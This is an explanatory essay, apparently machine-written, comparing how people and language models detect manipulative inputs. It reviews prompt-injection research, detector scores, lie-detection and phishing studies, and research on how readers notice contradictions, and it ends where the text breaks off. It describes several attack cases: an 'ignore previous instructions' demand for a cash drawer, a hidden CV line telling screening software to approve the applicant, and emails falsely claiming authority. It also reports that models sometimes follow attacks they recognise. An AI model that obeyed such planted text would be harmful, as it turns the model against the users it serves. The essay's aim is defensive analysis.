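# Can language models use contextual incoherence to detect manipulative inputs better than people?

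## What does it mean to say that people notice manipulation and machines do not?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read email, browse websites and take restaurant orders for people. Some of the text they receive comes from people trying to misuse them, and writers on computer security often say that a human in the same position would notice something was wrong. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan make this case in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay for IEEE Spectrum. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a double cheeseburger and large fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. They write that no worker would do it, but that language models do this sort of thing.

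They attribute the worker's refusal to three layers of defence, each building on the last. The first is a set of instincts and habits for judging tone, motive and risk from very little information, which make people especially careful about large or irreversible losses. The second is the norms of a group, whose members remember who has helped and who has cheated. The third comes from employers, who train staff in procedures, approvals and when to call a manager.

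Together the layers give a person a sense of context, which the essay divides into the perceptual (what one sees and hears), the relational (who is asking) and the normative (what is appropriate in a given role or situation). These can conflict, as when a worker follows the rules although the customer is angry, or an employee carries out a superior's order while believing that it breaks the rules. People also stop acting automatically and reconsider when something seems wrong. Schneier and Raghavan call this the interruption reflex. It matters most here because it requires both a detail that does not fit and a person who notices it before acting.

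On their account, models lack all this. A model does not learn whom to trust from repeated dealings with people, and it receives the different levels of context flattened into text. A chatbot will answer correctly if someone describes the drive-through and asks whether to give a customer all the money, but it cannot tell whether it is really working at the window or answering a hypothetical question. Training makes this worse because developers build models to give an answer rather than admit ignorance, to please, and to handle the average case, although security depends on handling rare cases. The essay concludes that current models are far more gullible than people and fall for flattery, false urgency and appeals to groupthink that would not fool a third-grader.

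Later work supports the point about flattened context. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds, even when a label gives its true source. The claim that models don't interrupt themselves looks overstated, however. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent (a model with tools that let it act). Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, while only 11% sought approval or confirmation before an action, and Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. These findings show that a model can stop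 to ask a question, but not that it can detect manipulation.

Schneier and Raghavan are unsure how deep the problem goes. They regard overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices and the lack of an interruption reflex as an engineering deficiency, but say that nobody knows whether a model can be immune to manipulation while trusted commands and untrusted text share one channel. For the drive-through, they recommend a narrow system that understands food orders and passes everything else to a manager. Staff already take over some orders, though not by design. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* reports that the chain has voice AI in more than 890 restaurants, and that mystery shoppers recorded staff stepping in 30% of the time, against 3% at Bojangles, which uses another supplier's system. Those figures do not measure gullibility, because a clerk may step in over a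 misheard order. The essay's anecdote about a customer who crashed a Taco Bell system by ordering 18,000 cups of water does not measure it either, and United Nations University's *When AI Takes Your Order* describes that episode as a prank.

### Which tricks the claim covers

The essay uses "prompt injection" for nearly any wording that gets a model to do what it normally would not, including a user's request for dangerous information presented as fiction. Many specialists call such a request jailbreaking, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he constantly saw people confuse the two terms. The following sections use the narrower sense, in which prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the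 UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. The drive-through customer is a borderline case, because the customer addresses the system directly, as a jailbreaker does, but robs the restaurant that the system serves.

Manipulative input, the wider term, is text or other material intended to make a person or a model believe or do something against the interest of the person served. It includes both prompt injections and fraudulent phone calls, which makes it possible to compare people and machines.

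Some writers doubt that the comparison is fair. When OpenAI likened prompt injection to scams and social engineering (manipulating people into doing things), The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called the parallel misleading because scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits the model's architecture. David C similarly argues that a database can keep instructions and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can trick into misusing its privileges.

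That is a good reason to expect different causes, and perhaps different fixes, but it does not show who gets fooled more often. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that some of the best tricks against models are ones people use on each other, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that the request is only a joke. Other tricks would not work on any human. Researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by spelling them out in ASCII art, pictures made of keyboard symbols, which a person would read as the same question in odd lettering.

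OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that models have become less vulnerable to bare commands planted in a web page, and that the most effective real-world attacks now resemble social engineering. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human employee would. This is a forecast from a company that sells such agents, but it is the opposite of what the drive-through example suggests.

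### When staff did hand over the money

Schneier and Raghavan concede that con artists fool people all the time, usually by working slowly. They mention the "big store" cons of the Depression, in which teams of swindlers set up entire fake businesses, and online frauds in which scammers slowly build trust before asking for money. They also concede that a man who claimed to be a police officer persuaded fast-food managers over the phone to strip-search employees. Lawrence Journal-World's *Strip-search hoax creates headaches for restaurants* reported that investigators suspected one caller of dozens of such hoaxes since 1999, at chains including Taco Bell, McDonald's, Wendy's and Burger King. Training did not reliably prevent them. In a statement that ABC News published as *McDonald's Response*, the company said it had given managers guidance about hoax calls several times before a 2004 incident.

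Callers have also persuaded fast food employees to take money from their restaurants. BG Independent News' *BG Police respond to suspected scam of fast food restaurant employee* describes an assistant manager in Bowling Green who took roughly $1,200 from her restaurant after a call that seemed to come from the official corporate number. The caller said that headquarters was under federal investigation and that she would become part of the investigation unless she moved the store's money at once. She bought two $250 prepaid cards and read out the numbers of one before she grew suspicious and drove back. The Associated Press (2018) reported that a McDonald's employee in New Jersey emptied the safe to buy gift cards for a man who said he was "from corporate", at a cost of $1,200.

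Newspapers mostly hear about the calls that work, so these cases cannot show how often staff comply. They do show that the example of the burger and the cash drawer is flawed, because that customer gives no reason for the demand, while the callers claimed a rank, described an emergency and warned of a penalty for delay. The essay gives a few such disguises, including a film crew and a head of security doing an audit, a slim chance of success, but it gives no figures. A fair test would present the same disguise to a person and a model.

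### Three ways an input can fail to fit

From here on, incoherence means that parts of a text don't fit with each other, with outside facts, or with the task and role at hand. A coherence check is any procedure that looks for such failures and treats them as a warning sign. Research on reading already distinguishes the first two kinds of failure. Baker, Zeliger-Kandasamy and DeWyngaert, in *Neuroimaging Evidence of Comprehension Monitoring*, list internal and external consistency among the standards readers use to evaluate their understanding.

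An email contradicts itself if it thanks the reader for yesterday's meeting and then regrets that the sender and reader have never met, and the reader can see this from the email alone. To notice a conflict with outside facts, the reader has to know those facts. Boston Police Department's *BPD Community Alert* (2025) warned of callers who posed as a delivery company and told shop staff to pay an overdue bill by putting cash from the safe into Bitcoin machines. The story is fairly consistent, but legitimate delivery companies never demand cryptocurrency, and staff who know that can hang up. The hidden line in the applicant's CV need not contain a contradiction or a falsehood; it is out of place because a CV should not give orders to the person or program assessing it.

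Mismatch with the task or role is the hardest of these to define. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) defines it using a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, in which the appropriateness of an information flow depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is, and under what conditions or authority it moves. The paper extends this theory from disclosures to actions in general. For example, a request to send out an employee's payslip fits the context if it comes from that employee but not if it comes from a supplier, even if the wording is identical.

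The misfit is between the text and something outside it, so a detector that sees only the text may be unable to detect it. (A detector is a classifier or a prompted model that labels an input as an attack or as benign.) Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In each pair, one email asserted that the recipient's email assistant already had authority to act, and the other made a neutral request. They tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, on these emails. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59. These scores count less against Prompt Guard than they seem to, because neither version saw the user's instructions to the assistant, and only those instructions could make the claim of authority false.

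Some manipulative inputs fit their context completely. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the head did approve it, the assistant should pay the refund, and ignoring the email would fail its user. If not, the claim of approval is the attack. The email is the same in both cases, so someone has to ask the department head to tell them apart.

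### Four claims in one

"People notice manipulation and machines do not" could mean that people are better at noticing contradictions, judging honesty, recognizing when a request does not fit its context, or refusing to act on such a request. A person or a model can have one of these abilities without the others.

The restaurant cases show that people can comply with a manipulative caller despite a warning sign or an attempt to verify the story. Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003) pointed out that the supposed police officer had phoned a Utah Applebee's collect, which real officers never do in an investigation. The staff went along anyway, and the newspaper's source attributed such compliance to fear of arrest. Bergmeier (2024), in *Local Taco Bell falls victim to alleged Bitcoin scam*, describes an employee in Salina who tried to verify the caller by asking him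 several questions. The caller had answers, and the employee went out and bought the Bitcoin. The interruption reflex worked in Salina, but the employee checked the story with the caller, who was certain to confirm it.

The evidence also differs from claim to claim. It is fairly direct for contradictions, because psychologists can plant an error in a passage, count the readers who report it, and give the same passage to a model. Such tests do not measure how well people judge honesty, because a lie need not contradict anything. In experiments, people tell lies from truths only slightly better than by guessing. Researchers have tested detectors of out-of-place requests on large collections of labelled attacks, but the closest equivalent for people is research on scams and deceptive web pages. Refusal can be observed only in what a person or agent does next, and models sometimes recognise an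 attack and still follow it.

Most of these measurements concern a monitor, a person or model that reads inputs or actions and flags suspicious ones. Its detection rate is the share of attacks or lies that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. The detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything catches every attack. For example, a shift manager who hangs up on every call from head office will never fall for a fake call, but will also reject every genuine one.

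How much false alarms matter depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that really are attacks or lies. Experimenters often set this rate high to get enough attacks to count. It is usually far lower in an ordinary inbox, so even a detector with a small false-positive rate may raise more false alarms than correct ones.

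## How well do people tell lies from truths, and what helps them?

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents, the earliest from 1941, in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

In a typical experiment, 41 judges watched 16 people speak for about 52 seconds each and decided whether each one was lying. Most of the judges were college students, and Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judges already knew the speaker, had received training or could use a polygraph. The 54% is therefore the accuracy of people who had almost nothing to judge by except a stranger's words and manner. A restaurant worker who takes a call from "head office" is also listening to a stranger, but knows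 how the restaurant runs and can phone someone else to check.

The best group of judges averaged 73% accuracy and the worst 31%, but sampling error accounted for nearly half of the variation between groups. Bond and DePaulo estimate that the true standard deviation between studies is only about 4.5 percentage points. They do not conclude that people are wholly unable to detect lies, since the gap between how judges rated truths and how they rated lies is larger than about 60% of the 474 social psychology effects they compared it with. This ability is still weak as a security measure, because a monitor with the same scores would detect only 47% of lies and wrongly flag 39% of truths.

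### Truth bias and the truth-default

The judges called roughly 56% of the statements true, although in most experiments only half were. This tendency to call too many statements true is known as truth bias. It explains much of the gap between 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies, because a judge who leans towards "true" gets more truths right and more lies wrong without being better at telling them apart.

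Warning people that they may hear lies does not make them more accurate overall. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, recalls a 1990 experiment with Steve McCornack in which a warning reduced truth bias but did not remove it. Later work showed that suspicious judges catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and that the gains and losses cancel out. Bond and DePaulo found the same trade-off across studies. Groups that caught more lies tended to misjudge more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths had a correlation of −0.53), which suggests that the groups differed mainly in how readily they judged a statement to be a lie.

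Stel and colleagues (2020) reported that people primed to distrust others rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. They attributed this to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this explanation because the signs people wrongly look for, such as averted eyes, have almost no relation to whether someone is lying. Relying on them should reduce accuracy to chance, not far below it. Levine thinks a result that extreme requires an unusual set of speakers.

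All these judges knew that they were supposed to look for lies, but Levine's truth-default theory also covers people who have not been told to look. On this theory, people take a message at face value, without considering that it might be false, unless something triggers suspicion. The trigger can be a known motive to lie, an odd manner, a statement that the listener already knows to be false, or a warning from a third party. Levine's essay *When to believe lies* illustrates this by introducing Levine as the author of a book on deception and then remarking that most readers will not have wondered whether Levine really wrote the book.

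Psychologists rely on the truth-default in their experiments. Many experiments use confederates, research assistants who pose as ordinary participants, and Levine writes that real participants almost never suspect them, so that accuracy is "near zero, not 54%". This is an observation rather than a measured rate, although Levine also cites a 2020 experiment with video clips for the wider claim that unprompted people hardly ever detect lies as they hear them. If this is right, the 54% figure overstates how well people detect lies in daily life, because the experimenter's question prompts participants to consider whether someone is lying. Without that question, people depend on the interruption reflex described by Schneier and Raghavan to make them suspicious, and a caller with a plausible story may never trigger it.

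Levine does not regard the truth-default as a defect, because most of what people hear is honest and they could hardly communicate if they checked every statement.

### How the share of lies changes the score

Whether trusting people is a good strategy depends on how often they lie, and laboratory studies set that rate artificially. Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, 343 judged equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalysed the same data using truth-default theory and discussed the implications of this 50–50 split, along with truth bias and the veracity effect. Levine's colleague Hee Sun Park gave the veracity effect its name, which refers to people's higher accuracy on truths than on lies.

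A simple formula, which deception researchers know as the Park–Levine probability model, gives the overall accuracy for any other mixture:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

With Bond and DePaulo's figures of 61% and 47%, it works out as follows:

| Share of lies | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% | 54.0% |
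| One tenth | 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47% | 59.6% |
| Nine tenths | 0.1 × 61% + 0.9 × 47% | 48.4% |

The judge is equally perceptive in all three rows, and only the mix of truths and lies changes. *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* reports the same pattern in three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose in a straight line as the share of honest messages increased, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they already knew the speaker.

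Overall accuracy is a bad measure of protection, because someone who believes everything scores 90% when a tenth of the messages are lies, yet catches none of them. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are lies, is more informative. Suppose judges with Bond and DePaulo's scores read 1,000 messages, of which 100 are lies, and their scores stay the same when lies are this rare. They flag 47 lies and 351 truths. Only 12% of the flagged messages are lies, against 10% of all messages, so a flag barely raises the chance that a message is a lie.

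### Wrong cues or weak cues

People around the world share a stereotype that liars fidget, avoid eye contact and can hardly speak. If relying on this stereotype explains people's low scores at detecting lies, teaching them better signs might help. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compare this explanation with another, that good signs are too scarce for anyone to do well.

Researchers have used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik published in 1952, to study why people misjudge lies. A judge cannot observe honesty directly and has to infer it from cues, as if looking through a lens. Each cue has two correlations, one with whether the speaker is lying and one with whether judges think so. If people rely on the wrong cues, a cue's correlation with judgments will be a poor guide to its correlation with lying. If they rely on the right cues and still fail,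 the two sets of correlations will be similar, but the correlations with lying will be small.

Hartwig and Bond correlated 66 behavioural cues with people's judgments of lying, using 153 samples. Judges mostly suspected speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Eye contact, which people say they rely on, had a correlation of only −0.15. The cues that predicted perceived lying largely matched those that predicted actual lying, with correlations of 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely use the wrong cues, and that their intuitions are better than their stated beliefs. Judges fail mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave too much alike.

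DePaulo and colleagues similarly found in an earlier review that nearly three quarters of the 158 cues they examined had no relation to deception. Teaching people the remaining cues may not help much. In *I Told You So!* (2026), a replication study, people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues rated truthful statements as slightly more credible but were no better at identifying lies.

In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) agrees that cues are weak but objects to the lens model's treatment of each one separately. Levine argues that cues come in bundles, which observers perceive as a single demeanour, such as confidence or friendliness. Some people's demeanour does not match their honesty. A smooth liar seems sincere, while an honest autistic person may seem deceptive. Observers tend to agree about such people, so a second observer may only repeat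 the first one's mistake. Wanting to be believed can also make someone look dishonest, as Bond and DePaulo found when they compared speakers with and without a special incentive to succeed.

### What contextual knowledge adds

If manner reveals so little, people can instead consider what the person says. Levine illustrates the difference with details. Counting the details in an account treats them as a cue. Asking whether each one makes sense in the circumstances and agrees with what else is known assesses the content, which requires knowledge of the context. For instance, any reader can see that 36% accuracy in a lie-detection experiment is poor, but only a reader who knows the research will notice that it is about three standard deviations below the average and wonder what went wrong. On this view, a message's plausibility depends on what the judge knows.

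Blair, Levine and Shaw tested the idea in ten studies, reported in *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010). Judges with contextual knowledge were right 75% of the time on average, against 57% for the control groups. In a passage quoted by the interrogation-training firm Reid in *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), the researchers explain why the speakers' manner cannot account for the difference. In every study but one, they varied only the contextual information, so any nonverbal signs of lying were the same for both groups.

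Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) gives Levine's example of the kind of information that helps people detect lies. An observer watches a video of a police officer interviewing a young man and has to decide whether the man is telling the truth. At first the observer can judge only whether he seems nervous or cooperative. Then the observer learns whether the man is a suspect, a witness or a victim, what the alleged crime is, and the basic facts of the case. The observer can now check the man's answers against this information and ask whether an innocent person in his position would have reason to give them.

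Ordinary familiarity with a subject can also help people detect lies. In a 2001 study that Levine cites, college students judged interviews about issues on their own campuses with 69% accuracy, but were close to chance on other interviews. Interviewers can seek out useful information themselves. According to Social Science Space, expert questioning has produced accuracy of up to 77%, and interviewers who held back evidence to see whether the suspect would contradict it reached 85%. Poor questions lower accuracy because they make honest people nervous and uncertain, which observers mistake for lying.

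These percentages come from different experiments, so they can't be ranked against each other. The researchers also chose context that was relevant to the question, whereas a person at work has to find out which facts matter. Even 75% accuracy produces many false alarms when lies are rare. If that figure held equally for lies and truths, judges reading 1,000 messages, 100 of them lies, would flag 75 lies and 225 truths. Three in four of their accusations would be false, which is well below the uninformed judges' 88% but still too many to act on without further checks.

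### How people discover real lies

Outside the laboratory, people seldom have to decide within a minute whether someone is lying. In 2002, Park and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and how they detected it. Most had found out long after hearing the lie, from other people, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they already knew, rather than from the liar's behaviour.

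Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, asked 70 criminology and psychology students in Spain how lies can be detected, and then how they had detected lies themselves. Among the 26 who described one particular lie, only 19% had mentioned contextual information in answer to the general question, but 73% did when they described the actual case. In those descriptions, 46% mentioned evidence, 42% a confession, 23% a third party and 23% a conflict with their own knowledge.

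This supports Park and colleagues only in part. Of the same 26 students, 81% also mentioned the liar's behaviour, and across the whole study behavioural cues still outnumbered contextual ones. One possible reason is that behaviour makes people suspicious and they then use evidence to decide whether they were lied to. Other researchers asked some people how they had come to suspect a lie and others how they had discovered it. The first group mentioned nonverbal behaviour significantly more often. Odd behaviour may therefore be a useful reason to start checking, even if it is a poor basis for deciding whether someone lied.

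People can only recall lies they discovered, so these recollections show how lies come to light but not what share of them does. They also show that the usual methods are slow. For example, an assistant manager might learn only the next morning that head office never called, after the restaurant's money has gone.

### When the lie fits the job

Contextual knowledge helps people detect a false account that conflicts with it, but a liar who knows the same context can avoid the conflict. The best measurements of this come from phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up a password. Many employers send staff harmless imitations and record how many click.

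The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a way to rate how hard phishing emails are to detect. The method, described in *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019), combines a count of observable cues with a rating of premise alignment. The cues include spelling errors, inconsistencies, odd sender addresses and threats. Premise alignment is how well the email's story fits the recipients' work and what they expect to receive. For a finance department, a notice of a missed payment has high alignment and a call for papers on biotechnology has low alignment.

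How closely a message matches a person's work also affects which cues they notice. An earlier workplace study by Greene and colleagues found that employees with no responsibility for invoices tended to notice the suspicious details in a fake one. Employees who paid invoices focused on what made it convincing and discounted or ignored those details.

Steves and colleagues applied the scale to seven exercises at NIST:

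| Email | Cues | Premise alignment | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the director's supposed Gmail account | 7 | High | 49.3% |
| Warning about visits to restricted websites | 14 | High | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | 8 | High | 20.5% |
| New voicemail | 11 | Medium | 11.6% |
| Valentine's e-card | 13 | Low | 11.0% |
| Order confirmation | 18 | Medium | 9.1% |
| Security token check | 12 | Medium | 8.7% |

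The website warning contained more cues that something was wrong than the security token email, yet its click rate was five times as high. The warning fitted NIST's real rules on internet use, which the organisation stresses to all new employees.

The emails differed in more than alignment. The website warning threatened disciplinary action, and the safety notice appeared to come from the head of the organisation. Each high-alignment email went to a single unit of 64 to 73 people, while the Valentine and security token emails went to about 5,000 staff each. Steves and colleagues used the click rates to decide how many cues counted as few, some or many, so these exercises illustrate the scale but cannot validate it.

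In a larger test, reported in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails, which had many cues and low alignment, to 15.0% for hard ones, which had few cues and high alignment. Because the two properties changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Neither a lecture nor a lecture with interactive practice in spotting suspicious details significantly changed click rates, although the untrained comparison group had only 462 people.

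The phishing results are consistent with the 75% accuracy that Blair, Levine and Shaw found, because their judges had information that helped separate honest accounts from false ones. An accounts clerk who knows only that invoices arrive every day cannot use that to tell a fake invoice from a real one. The clerk would also need to know which suppliers the company owes, and think to check.

Sometimes people are prompted to check a message only after they have clicked its link. Only 24.4% of the NIST employees who clicked the link in the security token email then entered data on the page it opened. Steves and colleagues, who report this figure, think the request for credentials made people suspicious, because NIST's annual training had concentrated on not sharing them. A colleague can sometimes prompt people to check, too. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first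 click for each email in each training group, and in 36% to 55% of cases somebody reported the email before anyone had clicked.

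## How often do readers notice contradictions?

Knowing the context helps a listener detect a lie only if the listener notices that the lie conflicts with it. Psychologists who study reading have tested how often people notice contradictions planted in a text.

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, made the task about as easy as such a test can be. They gave each of 94 psychology students three short texts, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. They told the students to search for contradictions and pointed out two in a practice text. The students worked at their own pace with the whole text in front of them. In two of the three texts, the last sentence contradicted the one just before it. The other text was a control with no planted contradiction. A detection counted only if the student wrote down the numbers of both sentences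 and explained the conflict.

In the media text, for example, the second-last sentence describes polls with "frequent fluctuations in candidate preference". One version of the last sentence then offers a reason for "this stability in the opinions of the electorate". Another version argues that confused citizens may stay out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions". The words "this stability" treat stability as given information, something the text has already established, whereas the other ending presents it as new. Half the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. The students missed the contradiction at these rates:

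| Length of text | Contradiction phrased as given | Contradiction phrased as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 5 of 47 (11%) | 15 of 47 (32%) |
| Three paragraphs | 17 of 47 (36%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

Glenberg and colleagues explain the effect of phrasing by how readers connect each sentence to what came before. A reader who sees "this stability" looks back for the stability it refers to and finds fluctuations instead. When the same claim is phrased as a new conclusion, the reader has no earlier statement to look for and adds it to the rest. Introductory paragraphs make the contradiction harder to notice because they give the reader more ideas to connect to the last sentence, and some of those connections don't reveal the conflict. These students expected a true-false test, however, and Glenberg and colleagues suggest that students preparing for an essay might have used the introduction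 to build a framework that made the contradiction easier to see.

Students also raised more false alarms on longer texts, reporting contradictions in 30% of the three-paragraph control texts and 17% of the one-paragraph ones, though the longer texts also contained more sentences to suspect. Across both phrasings, readers of the three-paragraph texts caught only about half of the planted contradictions.

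Most students who missed a contradiction believed they had understood the text. Of the 29 who missed it in the hardest condition, 24 rated their understanding at 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. Glenberg and colleagues call this the illusion of knowing. They suggest that readers assume they understand until something goes wrong, such as encountering an unfamiliar technical term. This assumption resembles Levine's truth-default, but these students were told to be suspicious, and many still missed the contradiction.

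### Slowing down without finding the problem

Readers sometimes react to a conflict that they cannot later identify. In *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, Baker and Anderson (1981) showed 90 students history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time, and recorded how long each sentence stayed on the screen. They created inconsistencies by changing a single word. In a passage on Moslem civilization, all industries were privately owned in one sentence, but the textile industry was government owned in the next. Students spent longer on sentences that conflicted with others. When the first two sentences of a paragraph conflicted, 31% of students went straight back to the first after reading the second, compared with 7.5% when the sentences were consistent.

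Psychologists call this slowing the consistency effect and widely interpret it as a sign that readers check a text's coherence effectively (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023, *Text validation*). But Baker and Anderson later showed the students the paragraphs again, told them that some contained inconsistencies, and asked which sentence was at fault. Only about two thirds of the answers were correct, and students who had slowed down did no better than those who had not. Of those who picked the right sentence, just under two thirds said they had noticed the problem while first reading, or roughly four in ten readers overall.

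Baker and Anderson had told half the students to look for inconsistencies, but the instruction made no difference on any measure. The researchers suspect that everyone was already reading carefully because they expected questions afterward. In a second study, 36 other students had to explain their answers. These students found the planted inconsistencies about as often as those in the first, but only 29% correctly judged the unaltered paragraphs to be consistent. Many objected to statements that conflicted with their beliefs about history. Readers who check a text against outside facts can therefore raise false alarms when they have the facts wrong.

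Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later asked them to recall what they had read. Many had failed to notice the contradiction. These readers often remembered only one of the two statements, remembered neither, or explained the contradiction away.

Otero and Kintsch reproduced this pattern with a computer model of comprehension. The model forms an overall interpretation by weighting important statements more heavily than minor ones, as ordinary readers do. It missed contradictions when Otero and Kintsch exaggerated that weighting. On this account, people who miss contradictions read normally in other respects, but trust their overall interpretation or prior beliefs too much to let a conflicting statement change them. The simulation can show that this mechanism would produce the errors,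 but not that readers' minds work the same way.

### The Moses illusion

Conflicts with well-known facts are also easy to miss. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981, after warning participants that some questions might be impossible to answer. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2021) reports that participants who knew the relevant facts still answered 52.3% of the questions with such errors as if nothing were wrong. When Erickson and Mattson turned these questions into statements for people to judge true or false, the figure fell to 26.5%. In a later study described in Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020), Duke undergraduates who knew the right answers missed the error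 in 41% of distorted questions.

More time to think helps only somewhat. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 100 Americans 20 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. Every question included an option to say that it could not be answered as written. Participants first had five seconds to reply while remembering a pattern of crosses, and they correctly rejected 20.4% of the distorted questions. When they could then think for as long as they liked, they still rejected only 35.9%, though they answered 92% of the ordinary questions correctly. Participants were less confident when they answered distorted questions wrongly than when they answered ordinary ones. Like the students who slowed down, they seem to have sensed a problem without acting on it.

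The usual explanation is that people compare a question with memory only until the match seems good enough. Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Bible, so readers often miss the error when a question names Moses instead of Noah. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier, who review this research in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep* (2016), regard partial matching as a sensible shortcut, because close checking takes effort and most of what people read is accurate.

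Expert knowledge reduces the illusion without removing it. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history to look for errors in questions from both fields. One question was in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were actually searching for gold. The students did better in their own field but still missed about a third of the errors there. They missed some even when the key words were bold and underlined, so they had probably not just skipped those words.

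*Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) varied how many of the questions were distorted and found that people caught errors more often when errors were more common. This suggests that attacks are harder to notice in an ordinary inbox, where nearly every message is genuine.

An error's place in the sentence also affects whether people notice it. In *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, Baker and Wagner (1987) had 32 students judge whether each of 64 spoken sentences was true or false. The students caught 89% of false facts in main clauses and 81% of those in subordinate clauses, such as that Emerald City was "named after the precious red stone". In an earlier experiment they describe, a passage referred in passing to Ronald Reagan's time as governor of Montana. Only 24% of students noticed the error when told to underline anything hard to understand, and 51%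 did when warned about false facts. Most of the students knew that Reagan had governed California.

This seems to conflict with Glenberg and colleagues' finding that readers catch more contradictions when the wording presents the contradictory information as given, since the aside about Reagan's career does that too. The results probably differ because readers have to look in different places. They need the previous sentence to make sense of "This stability", but they can understand the Reagan passage without recalling which state he governed.

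### Checking every sentence

If people overlook errors because they are not checking for them, requiring them to check each sentence should help. *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) tested this with stories that contained false statements about the world. Readers tend to absorb such errors and later repeat them as answers to trivia questions. Neither a warning nor simpler prose reduced this tendency. In a third experiment, readers had to mark whether each sentence contained an error, and they later repeated fewer of the errors, though still some.

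The readers' marks were not very accurate. Marsh and colleagues reprint figures showing that, for easy facts, readers flagged 35% of the sentences that misstated the fact and 17% of those that stated it correctly. For harder facts, they flagged 31% of the false sentences and 26% of the correct ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random. Lisa Fazio, writing in The Conversation, puts the overall detection rate at about 30% and estimates that the readers knew enough to catch at least 70% of the errors. By her figures, they missed more than half of the errors they knew enough to catch, and some of those they flagged may have been lucky guesses.

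Baker and Wagner's listeners did far better, but they heard isolated sentences, about two thirds of which were false. The sentences were about facts that students in a preliminary study had judged with great confidence. A reader of fiction also has to follow characters and a plot, which leaves less attention for checking.

Highlighting the suspect words does not solve the problem either. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) printed some of the phrases that needed checking in red, so readers only had to decide whether those phrases were correct. This made readers more likely to repeat the errors later, even errors that contradicted well-known facts. Eslick and colleagues conclude that readers fail to evaluate what they read, even when they know which phrase to evaluate. A warning that only highlights part of an email could fail for the same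 reason, although the readers in this experiment were not looking for fraud.

### When a human monitor is likely to miss a conflict

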